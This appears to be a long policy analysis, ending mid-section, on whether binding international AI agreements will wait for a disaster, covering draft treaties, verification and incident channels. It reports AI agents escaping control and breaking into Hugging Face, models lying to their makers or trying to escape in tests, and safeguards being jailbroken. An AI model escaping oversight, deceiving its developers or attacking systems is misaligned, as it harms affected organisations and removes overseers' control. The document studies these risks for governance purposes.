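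The link to trade also makes the AI dialogue fragile, because the dialogue could easily end if the trade truce collapses. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that large disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they may have to decide whether to continue the truce.

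Public pressure is another possible cause, though it is hard to separate from the incident. ChinaTechNews reported that the agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter AI regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, some of whom were presumably reacting to the attack. But public alarm had not obviously persuaded Trump, who on 14 September called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. His government announced the agreement with China eleven days later, which suggests that it saw other benefits in the agreement.

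The United States and China would probably still have announced an AI dialogue in September without the July attack. It is less certain that they would have announced the channel. The attack and the ship incident both made the channel easier to justify, and no public evidence shows which mattered more to the negotiators.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Paris Call promises outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

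The call is a political declaration, like France's 2018 Paris Call for cyberspace, and it lets each signatory decide when outside testing is appropriate. It has the advantage of including OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic, which has had similar incidents. If both share alerts promptly, other developers could learn from accidents that the American state laws do not require companies to report.

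The July incident may well have influenced the promise of shared alerts, which addresses a problem the incident exposed. The idea of outside testing predates the incident. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments, including to consider outside evaluation of their models. Google and Meta joined that pledge but not the Paris Call, so the Hugging Face attack did not bring every leading company into the new declaration.

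### Appeals at the United Nations

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence for governments. The panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, about two weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) describes the report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

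The United Nations presented that report as the first in a series, to be followed by regular assessments and thematic briefs as AI developed. The panel's September 2026 brief is therefore part of a programme that did not result from the July incident, although an incident can influence which subject a panel takes up first. The panel's findings may help governments agree on what happened and why, but they are not binding.

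On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The proposal goes further than the Paris Call or the US–China agreement, but only governments can turn it into rules. Guterres had already supported the idea of an international AI agency since 2023, though the July attack may have given him a reason to set a deadline.

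The July petition by AI employees, the September speeches at the General Assembly and the Bridgetown Call can put pressure on governments, but they create no legal duties.

Guterres needs the support of the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same summit, Xi asked for safety coordination between the United States and China. The United States has so far been willing to discuss incidents with China, but not to accept rules written by other countries.

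## Will a binding AI agreement wait for a worse incident?

Governments could agree to report serious AI incidents to one another even if nothing worse than the July 2026 break-in happens, because they would give up little by doing so. They are much less likely to accept binding limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, unless something changes what they stand to gain from building it. A worse incident might do that, but it could also make them build faster.

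Governments have already written one binding agreement on AI without a disaster prompting them to. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The argument about waiting for a crisis, however, concerns rules for the most dangerous systems.

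### Why some analysts expect a crisis first

Wilkinson and colleagues argue in the Chatham House study that the United States and China have strong reasons to refuse binding rules. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so a treaty offers it little. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a model. Many other countries depend on one of the two for chips and models, and put access to them ahead of strict rules.

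Governments also know less about AI models than the companies do. Regulators mostly rely on developers to report on their own models or to grant access voluntarily. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major private labs spend in a week.

They think a crisis could help by forcing quick decisions and weakening opponents, but American opposition still stopped the Swiss amendment on reactor safety after Fukushima. Their account of American interests explains resistance to limits on development better than resistance to incident reporting, which the United States has a reason to want because no American law can make a Chinese company report an escaped model.

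Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that meaningful international institutions for AI are nearly impossible to build before political incentives shift. The opening example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The victors of the First World War had kept building warships for years despite the expense, and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

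Leicht adds that governments change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a minor subject. It almost failed once AI became a major economic and political issue, because ministers and heads of government had little reason to trust compromises officials had made under different priorities. A treaty that diplomats began because of deepfakes or lost jobs could fail in the same way when leaders started to worry about weapons. This is a good argument against a long, detailed treaty, whether diplomats start it before or after a crisis, but a weaker one against a short treaty with an easy amendment procedure, like the convention on safety at sea.

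Some of Leicht's evidence is out of date. Leicht took governments' muted response to an American plan to sort countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips as a sign that foreign ministries had not grasped how much AI mattered. By November 2026, the American and Chinese leaders were discussing AI safety at a summit.

Leicht's own examples also suggest that incentives can shift without a disaster. The naval race ended because of its cost. Leicht's other model, the 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme, followed years of sanctions and negotiation, and no nuclear accident or attack prompted it. The deal was also fragile, since the United States left it in 2018.

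### The case for acting now

In September 2026, several well-known lawyers and former officials called for international action on AI before a disaster happens. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology executives' warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. Harold Koh is a former chief lawyer of the State Department.

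Warnings from executives are useful because industry opposition often delays safety rules. DuPont's acceptance of limits in 1986 made the ozone treaty easier to agree on. But an executive's speech is not a focusing event, and sceptics can dismiss it as advertising. Companies may also support regulation in general but resist particular rules, as the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act accused OpenAI of doing.

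In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü (2026) point out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü led the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. The Elders, a group of former leaders that includes Robinson, made a similar case four days later. They want the United States and China to begin negotiating common safety standards, and cite as precedents the limits on nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer.

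These precedents show that rivals can agree on strict rules, but they are weaker evidence of when rivals will do so. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, and states signed the ban on the weapons in 1993, after the Cold War. By contrast, neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet concluded that it would be better off with a less capable AI industry.

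A separate campaign wants governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, announced in September 2025 that more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI leaders supported it. He said the aim is to prevent large and possibly irreversible harm, "not to react after a major incident occurs" (*Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

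The most pessimistic argument for acting now is that a useful warning may never come. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would not attempt a clumsy escape that they could stop in time. Any disaster that humanity survived would therefore probably come from a weaker system, and people might fix that system's faults without worrying about stronger ones.

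This depends on AI passing quickly from too weak to do great harm to too strong to stop. If it spends several years in between, serious but survivable incidents are more likely. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares's practical advice would hold, because they want governments both to act before a warning and to be ready for one.

### What an effective warning shot would need

The 2026 essay on warning shots lists eight conditions for an event to bring about an effective response:

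1. **Likely.** The event has to be plausible, given what people know about AI.
2. **Timely.** It must happen while governments can still prevent the larger danger.
3. **Visceral.** It must make a strong impression.
4. **Sudden.** People must experience it as a single moment, or they will get used to it as it unfolds.
5. **Unexpected.** It must surprise people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs. They may dismiss a small surprise as bad luck.
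6. **Attributed to AI.** People must believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
7. **Followed by a backlash.** It must turn people against further AI development.
8. **Matched by an available response.** Advocates in a good position to act must already have a workable policy.

The essay leaves the eighth condition out of its assessments because that condition depends more on preparation than on the event. It concludes that quite possibly no event will meet enough of the other seven.

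Some of the conditions conflict with each other. An event bad enough to make a strong impression may require a very capable AI, and so may come too late. Campaigners who explain the danger in advance make it easier for people to recognise AI as the cause, but they also make the event less surprising.

History supports some of the conditions better than others. Chernobyl was sudden, visceral and easy to attribute, but governments did not have to turn against nuclear power to adopt the two conventions of 1986, which they negotiated at an agency that promotes it. The July break-in was also sudden and easy to attribute, but it did too little visible harm to be visceral.

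### An AI-assisted pandemic

People who discuss warning shots often think first of a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help. It would be visceral, sudden and, for most people, unexpected. According to the essay, it is also plausible, because AI already increases the number of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen. Companies' safeguards are imperfect, and users can remove them from open models, whose weights anyone can download.

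A pandemic is less certain to produce an agreement in time, because it could occupy governments for years while AI companies kept working almost normally. Technology companies kept developing new products during COVID-19, and many people became more dependent on those products during lockdowns.

Attribution is a much larger problem. Scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. Investigators of an AI-assisted pandemic would have to show that someone had made the pathogen, and then that AI had given that person significant help, though the pathogen itself might contain no evidence of it.

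The best evidence would probably be a record of the person's conversations with a model. The essay gives several reasons why investigators might not find one:

- The company may have deleted the conversation because its filters did not recognise it as dangerous. Filters that failed to block the request may also have failed to flag it.
- The company may prefer to hide its part in the disaster.
- The attacker may have divided the work among several accounts and models.
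- A careful attacker would avoid a monitored service altogether and use an open model.

Ordinary police work could still succeed. Investigators might find the attacker's computer, or the attacker might confess, but this can be slow. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, even though the attack killed only five people in one country. A policy window would probably have closed by then.

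A strong rumour might be enough for a public backlash, but not for a treaty. If American officials blamed a Chinese open model for a pandemic and China denied it, the accusation would be more likely to end talks than to start them.

Even if everyone accepted that AI had helped, they would still have to choose between less AI and more. Scientists would be using AI to design vaccines and track the disease, so restricting it during the emergency might seem reckless. *Will there be warning shots?* predicts that companies would say the attack proved that the real danger was the wrong people using AI, and would ask for freedom to build better pandemic defences. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, companies could argue that a more intelligent one would have noticed.

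Research on making viruses more dangerous offers a discouraging precedent. Biosecurity experts had warned about it before 2020, and few laboratories do it. Many scientists thought COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory accident. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares found that this research was still largely unhindered around the world in August 2025, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. They suspect that the pandemic made the issue more partisan and therefore harder to settle.

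An AI-assisted pandemic would therefore more likely lead to rules on biology than to limits on AI. Governments might require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their orders, or require AI developers to test whether their models can help make pathogens. These rules could save many lives, but they would not achieve the essay's goal of stopping the development of more capable AI in general.

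### A cyberattack on infrastructure

A cyberattack on a power grid, water supply or hospital network would be easier to blame on AI. AI agents can leave signs of their work, such as code that changes faster than any person could type. The company that supplies the model may also notice the attack. In 2025 Anthropic detected and partly disrupted an operation in which an AI agent had done most of the hacking by itself.

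An attack's effect on daily life seems to matter more than its sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The attackers never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

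Cyberattacks are now so familiar that another might surprise nobody. The one that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026 gave nobody reason to revise their view of what was possible, and investigators had not confirmed that the attackers used AI. The essay suggests that only an unusually destructive attack, or one in which AI proved unexpectedly powerful, would shock people.

The likely response is again to use more AI. Anthropic has argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. That is reasonable for a single hospital or power company, which cannot make attackers give up their tools. The argument becomes less persuasive if defenders keep losing, and the essay accepts that the public would eventually lose patience.

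If another country's government were behind the attack, the blame would probably fall on that country, as it did on North Korea after WannaCry.

### Getting used to alarms

A long series of small incidents can make a large one seem normal. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, some people argued around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and the public has mostly been indifferent. The tests were artificial, the behaviour was rare, and each new report was a little less newsworthy than the last.

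Research on climate change suggests that this tendency is general, and it also suggests a partial remedy. In experiments, the cognitive scientist Rachit Dubey and his colleagues found that people perceived a greater change when shown whether a lake had frozen each winter than when shown its gradually rising temperatures. Safety researchers could likewise report whether a model had crossed a fixed line, such as escaping from a standard test environment, instead of publishing another score.

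A record of similar incidents can also help those who want rules, because it makes the latest one harder to describe as a freak accident.

### Blaming one company or repairing one fault

Governments may treat an incident as the fault of a single company. California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, and a court could order the company to pay or to change its practices without affecting any other developer. Competitors would have reason to encourage the view that only one company is at fault. Research has long found that audiences blame individuals when journalists present an event as isolated, and look for wider causes when journalists present it as part of a pattern.

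Chernobyl shows that countries can agree on a treaty even when they can blame the accident on someone else. Western governments could correctly say that they did not use the Soviet reactor design. They still accepted a duty to report accidents at their own plants, because any country might have one and they wanted warning of everyone else's. Agreeing on a common design standard was much harder. The escape of AI agents is also difficult to blame on OpenAI alone, because Anthropic has reported similar incidents.

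A related danger is that nobody will know what to fix after an AI disaster. When a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire far worse. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which usually train a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. If a government demanded a fix, it might get a model that only appeared safe. Technical rules written soon after a disaster would carry the same risk.

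### Dependence on the systems that failed

By the time a serious incident happens, hospitals, banks and armies may be unable to manage without the AI that caused it. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a simultaneous failure at several large AI providers that spreads to banking, healthcare and food distribution. Officials facing such a failure would prefer a quick repair to a long suspension.

The same pressure weakened the 1994 rules on closing unsafe nuclear reactors.

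Dependence can also lead to stricter rules. Governments could not close the banks after 2008, so they tightened regulation instead. Customers who rely on an AI service have a strong interest in its reliability. Dependence therefore makes a ban less likely after a disaster but may make standards and inspections more likely.

### A race to match a rival's power

The worst incident for an agreement would be one that frightened governments by showing how useful AI was. If one country's drones destroyed a much larger force because AI had written better software for them, generals elsewhere would ask for the same software. The public might agree, since few voters would prefer to send soldiers, and Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing military casualties by up to 30 per cent.

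In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that the United States and China do not have to race, and that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each. Whether they are right depends on how much a government would gain by racing while its rival held back.

A simple model shows why the type of shock matters. Two governments each choose to hold back or race without knowing what the other will do. The scores below are invented, and a higher score is better for the government choosing. The last column shows how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too.

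| Situation | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shock | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | More than 67% |
| A shock shows that AI is hard to control | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |
| A shock shows that AI wins wars | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |

In the first row, a government that sees a 70 per cent chance of its rival holding back expects 2.8 points from holding back too (0.7 × 4) and 2.7 from racing (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2). At 60 per cent, racing is better. A shock that makes AI look dangerous to its owner lowers the value of racing, so a government needs less trust in its rival before it will hold back. If the shock instead makes AI look decisive in war, racing alone becomes worth more than mutual restraint, and a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

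Real events may support both lessons. The July break-in showed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents and that those agents could break into a well-known technology company. Officials responsible for safety and those responsible for cyber operations could read the same report and recommend opposite policies.

### Narrow agreements and limits on frontier AI

Most of these difficulties would hinder some agreements far more than others. States could accept a duty to report escaped models without public hostility to AI, a full explanation of the cause or a willingness to switch anything off. The United States and China could start by settling the terms of the incident channel they have already announced and making those terms legally binding.

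Leicht expects several small openings for agreement instead of one large one. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks or pathogen development might lead governments to cooperate against misuse. The spread of powerful models to terrorists might unite governments that distrust each other, much as China, Russia and the United States all supported the Iran deal. Governments might also act together if economic disruption from AI caused mass migration. None of these would produce a treaty on AI as a whole.

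Limits on frontier development require much more of governments. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. A government that joined such an agreement would give up future military and economic advantages and would need to be sure its rivals were doing the same.

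*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can limit frontier development in ways they can verify and outsiders can audit. Leicht accepts that verification methods have improved but doubts that governments will allow them. Even modest checks could reveal a model's size or the computing power used to train it, and both governments increasingly treat such facts as secrets. Khrushchev resisted test-ban inspectors for a similar reason.

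People who want strict limits may worry that a narrow agreement will use up the political will for a broader one. The 1963 partial test ban gives this worry some support, since a complete ban came only 33 years later and has still not entered into force. But the superpowers had repeatedly failed to agree on a complete ban before 1963, so the partial one probably did not displace it. A working incident channel for AI would at least give both governments reliable information about how often models escape, which they would need before agreeing that development had become too dangerous.

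### Forecasts

Numerical forecasts of a binding AI agreement are scarce. More people have estimated the chance of a warning shot. In an informal online discussion, one researcher who doubts that people should plan around warning shots put the chance of one ever happening at 12 per cent, but stressed that the figure was unreliable. The researcher meant an event widely blamed on AI that was about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly (at least about 300 deaths).

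The estimate is too rough to rely on, but it shows where people disagree. If the chance of such an event is 12 per cent, and half of such events would lead to a binding agreement, the chance of an agreement this way is 6 per cent. Someone who thought the event 80 per cent likely would put the chance of an agreement at 40 per cent. Assuming one half may be generous, since many past disasters produced no treaty.

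If states moved as quickly as they did on the first conventions after Chernobyl, they could sign a treaty on reporting AI incidents five months after a disaster. Limits on frontier AI would impose burdens more like those of the reactor safety convention, which took effect ten and a half years after Chernobyl. At that pace, if a disaster happened in January 2027, binding limits would take effect in mid-2037.

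## What draft texts for an AI agreement already exist?

Researchers have drafted at least three treaties that would limit the training of frontier AI models, and others have described such a treaty without drafting one. No government appears to have proposed any of them for negotiation. None of the three drafts is a short treaty on reporting incidents.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft in November 2025. The first of its 15 articles bans artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce such a system, so the draft limits the size of training runs. Any unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and inspectors would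 not have to prove the developer's intent.

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of existing models | Banned |

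These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the cap. The draft would allow people to keep using those models but not to retrain them heavily.

Governments would enforce the training limits by controlling chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, they would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone breaking the training cap on an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would make very slow progress.

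Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared data centres to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. A technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that made AI more capable or compliance harder to verify.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. The Council would decide by consensus, including on whether to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring both to keep monitoring each other with their own intelligence services, as the superpowers did under Cold War arms treaties.

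The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a version for many countries, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It keeps the same training limits but gives control to an international agency with a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year, the number of inspections the Americans usually wanted in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. This would make inspections harder to block, but it would let other countries outvote the two countries whose consent matters most.

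None of its 15 articles says how many countries must ratify it, so by default every negotiating state would have to.

### Countries that refuse to join

A single developer anywhere could defeat the purpose of either MIRI text, so both put pressure on countries that don't join. Members would deny those countries advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Given credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council, and as a last resort they could sabotage or bomb the data centre involved. They would have to explain the attack publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended.

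These provisions have the weakest legal basis of any in the drafts. A treaty cannot impose duties on a country that has not consented to it. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The book's version argues that self-defence can include striking first to prevent superintelligence, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that the agreement would make war less likely by offering them alternatives.

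Taiwan is a separate difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China would not accept it as an ordinary member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would supervise advanced AI without banning it outright. The paper lists the treaty's provisions but does not draft articles.

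National AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test models, would choose and revise a computing threshold. They would test any model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would have to report how much computing their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and the United States and China would both have to join.

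The proposal gives no number for the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so governments might argue over the number for a long time.

A bigger problem is that the power to pause depends on tests that cannot yet show a model is safe, as the British institute has acknowledged. The treaty would require institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Depending on how strictly they applied this standard, they might stop every model above the threshold or could approve anything that passed the available tests. Institutes might also have to judge their own countries' companies, because foreign testers may not get the necessary security clearance. In March 2025 China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did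 similar work.

### Other proposals and a treaty signed in Shanghai

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote an earlier treaty text in 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. They proposed a cap of 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of MIRI's, and governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the proposed cap. Miotti (2026) called again for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI.

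*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes an International AI Agency, which would harmonise and monitor national rules, and a Secure Chips Agreement, which would build on existing export controls to stop the spread of advanced chips.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes as an intergovernmental body. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Brazil and Serbia among the signatories. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), China's foreign minister signed for his country, and the organisation will promote cooperation and try to ensure that AI is "beneficial,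 safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no inspections, limits on training or duty to report incidents.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on the same day, so the incident cannot have prompted this treaty. The new organisation could still give governments a place to negotiate after a later incident, as the IAEA did after Chernobyl. It would be less useful for that purpose without the United States, which neither news report lists as a member.

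### How a limit would end

Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until AI development no longer threatened catastrophe, which they think could take decades. They suggest conditions for lifting them, such as a safety research field that has succeeded for years, but don't specify the details.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight earlier arrangements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, and finds that none specified conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. They mainly had rules for countries that wanted to leave early.

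Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a limit by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. No condition does well on all four. For example, a fixed end date is easy to verify, but AI might still be dangerous on that date, and developers could spend the final months preparing to race.

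Progress in safety would be a more accurate guide but harder to confirm. In one study that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and no tester got harmful answers in every one of the ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Governments could instead lift the limits after a period without AI incidents. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident, and a good record under the limits would be little evidence of what would happen without them.

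Finke recommends limits that start at once and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A government that wanted the limits to end could exploit this by rejecting every proposal and then refusing an extension. Finke suggests that only some members might need to agree before moving to the next phase, which would reduce this risk.

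Finke would also let a country leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. This assumes that a country outside the agreement might suddenly build a large data centre, which has taken as little as four months, and that members would need time to stay ahead. The MIRI texts require 12 months' notice. Under the book's version, a departing country must also give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable, and it could still face attack afterwards. MIRI's rule is meant to stop a departing country from rejoining the AI race, which Finke's rule allows. But a government that wanted to leave to build more powerful AI would have little reason to obey it.

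The table compares the most developed proposals.

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty language | Yes | Yes | No, describes a treaty | No, describes terms for ending one |
| What it restricts | Large training runs, chips and some research | The same | Models that safety institutes judge too risky | Large training runs |
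| What triggers a duty | 10²² operations, or more than 16 H100s | The same | A threshold the institutes set | A computing limit, with no number given |
| Who verifies | A technical body, the United States and China | A new international agency | Safety institutes, private auditors and possibly an international body | Left to other proposals |
| Who must join | The United States and China first | No number given | The United States and China | Assumes NATO members and China |
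| How a party leaves | 12 months' notice, under supervision | 12 months' notice, after giving up large chip clusters | Not specified | 4 months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |

### Training that outruns the thresholds

A common objection to limits on computing is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ operations in 2025 would take 10²² a little over four years later, too few for its training to be monitored. If the number fell to a sixth each year, this would take about two and a half years. Even at the slower rate, governments would have to lower the limit on chips from 16 H100s to one within about two and a half years to keep the same protection.

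The drafters reply that they set the thresholds low to leave a margin. They add that the technical body's director-general could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, subject to the Council's approval after 30 days. But governments cannot keep lowering the thresholds until they cover home computers, so the draft depends mainly on stopping research into more efficient training.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and the book's version would also let them monitor researchers' jobs and whereabouts. The drafters acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument will persuade only those who think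 superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Research is also harder to verify than chips because inspectors cannot see ideas that no one has written down.

The research ban would be even harder to maintain if AI did much of the research. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive checks.

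Scholefield and colleagues would let safety institutes revise the threshold and add measures other than computing power. This avoids a research ban, but it would not help institutes find a dangerous model trained on a few chips.

### Inspections and secrets

The MIRI agreement would expose a lot of commercial and military information. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body. The body could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and it would share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments. The copies would include the model's weights, which China does not want outsiders to see.

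Under the draft agreement, inspectors would examine sensitive data on site and could not take storage devices away, and a record would be kept of who had seen the data. The book's version protects secrets better, because the agency would disclose information about a training run only if it found a violation. Neither version would reassure a government that believed its rival had recruited one of the inspectors.

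Better technology might reduce the problem. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, proposes installing verification hardware in data centres and building a shared centre that could check results without revealing private data. According to the report, governments could verify rules on data centres this way within a few years if they made a serious effort. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes chips that could prove how they had been used without revealing the training method. Until such tools are ready, inspectors would need physical access.

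The negotiators of the 1963 test ban avoided a similar dispute by leaving out underground nuclear tests. That solution would not suit a limit on AI training. Intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, but they would struggle to tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

### The benefits governments would give up

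Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead over China, which Finke estimates at about seven months. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But either the United States or China could veto those exceptions.

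Their main argument is that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. If the estimate is roughly right, even very large economic losses could be worth accepting. But a government that thinks the chance is one in 10,000, or that the danger is decades away, would see the losses as certain and the benefit as uncertain, and better drafting cannot settle that disagreement.

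The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would sacrifice less because it would allow any model that the institutes approved, but it would provide less protection if their tests missed a dangerous ability.

### What governments have taken up

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. They repeated this when their paper appeared in conference proceedings on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

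At the United Nations that September, world leaders called for pacing and coordination on AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the speeches on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

The US–China incident channel resembles an early step in MIRI's plan for reaching its draft agreement gradually. In that step, the two governments would set up secure links between senior AI and cybersecurity officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They have announced a channel but no requirement to give advance notice of training runs. There is no public evidence that the negotiators used MIRI's draft.

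## How can a text be made ready before an incident?

Governments can settle most of an emergency agreement on AI before they are willing to sign one. Wilkinson and colleagues call such texts "off-the-shelf" and set three conditions for them. Governments must settle the core in advance, including the main duties and a general approach to handling violations. The text must be modular, so that governments can use the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later. It should rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible.

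A ready draft saves the time negotiators would spend on wording, but it cannot make governments want an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues' main example took more than seven years.

### The Kigali Amendment

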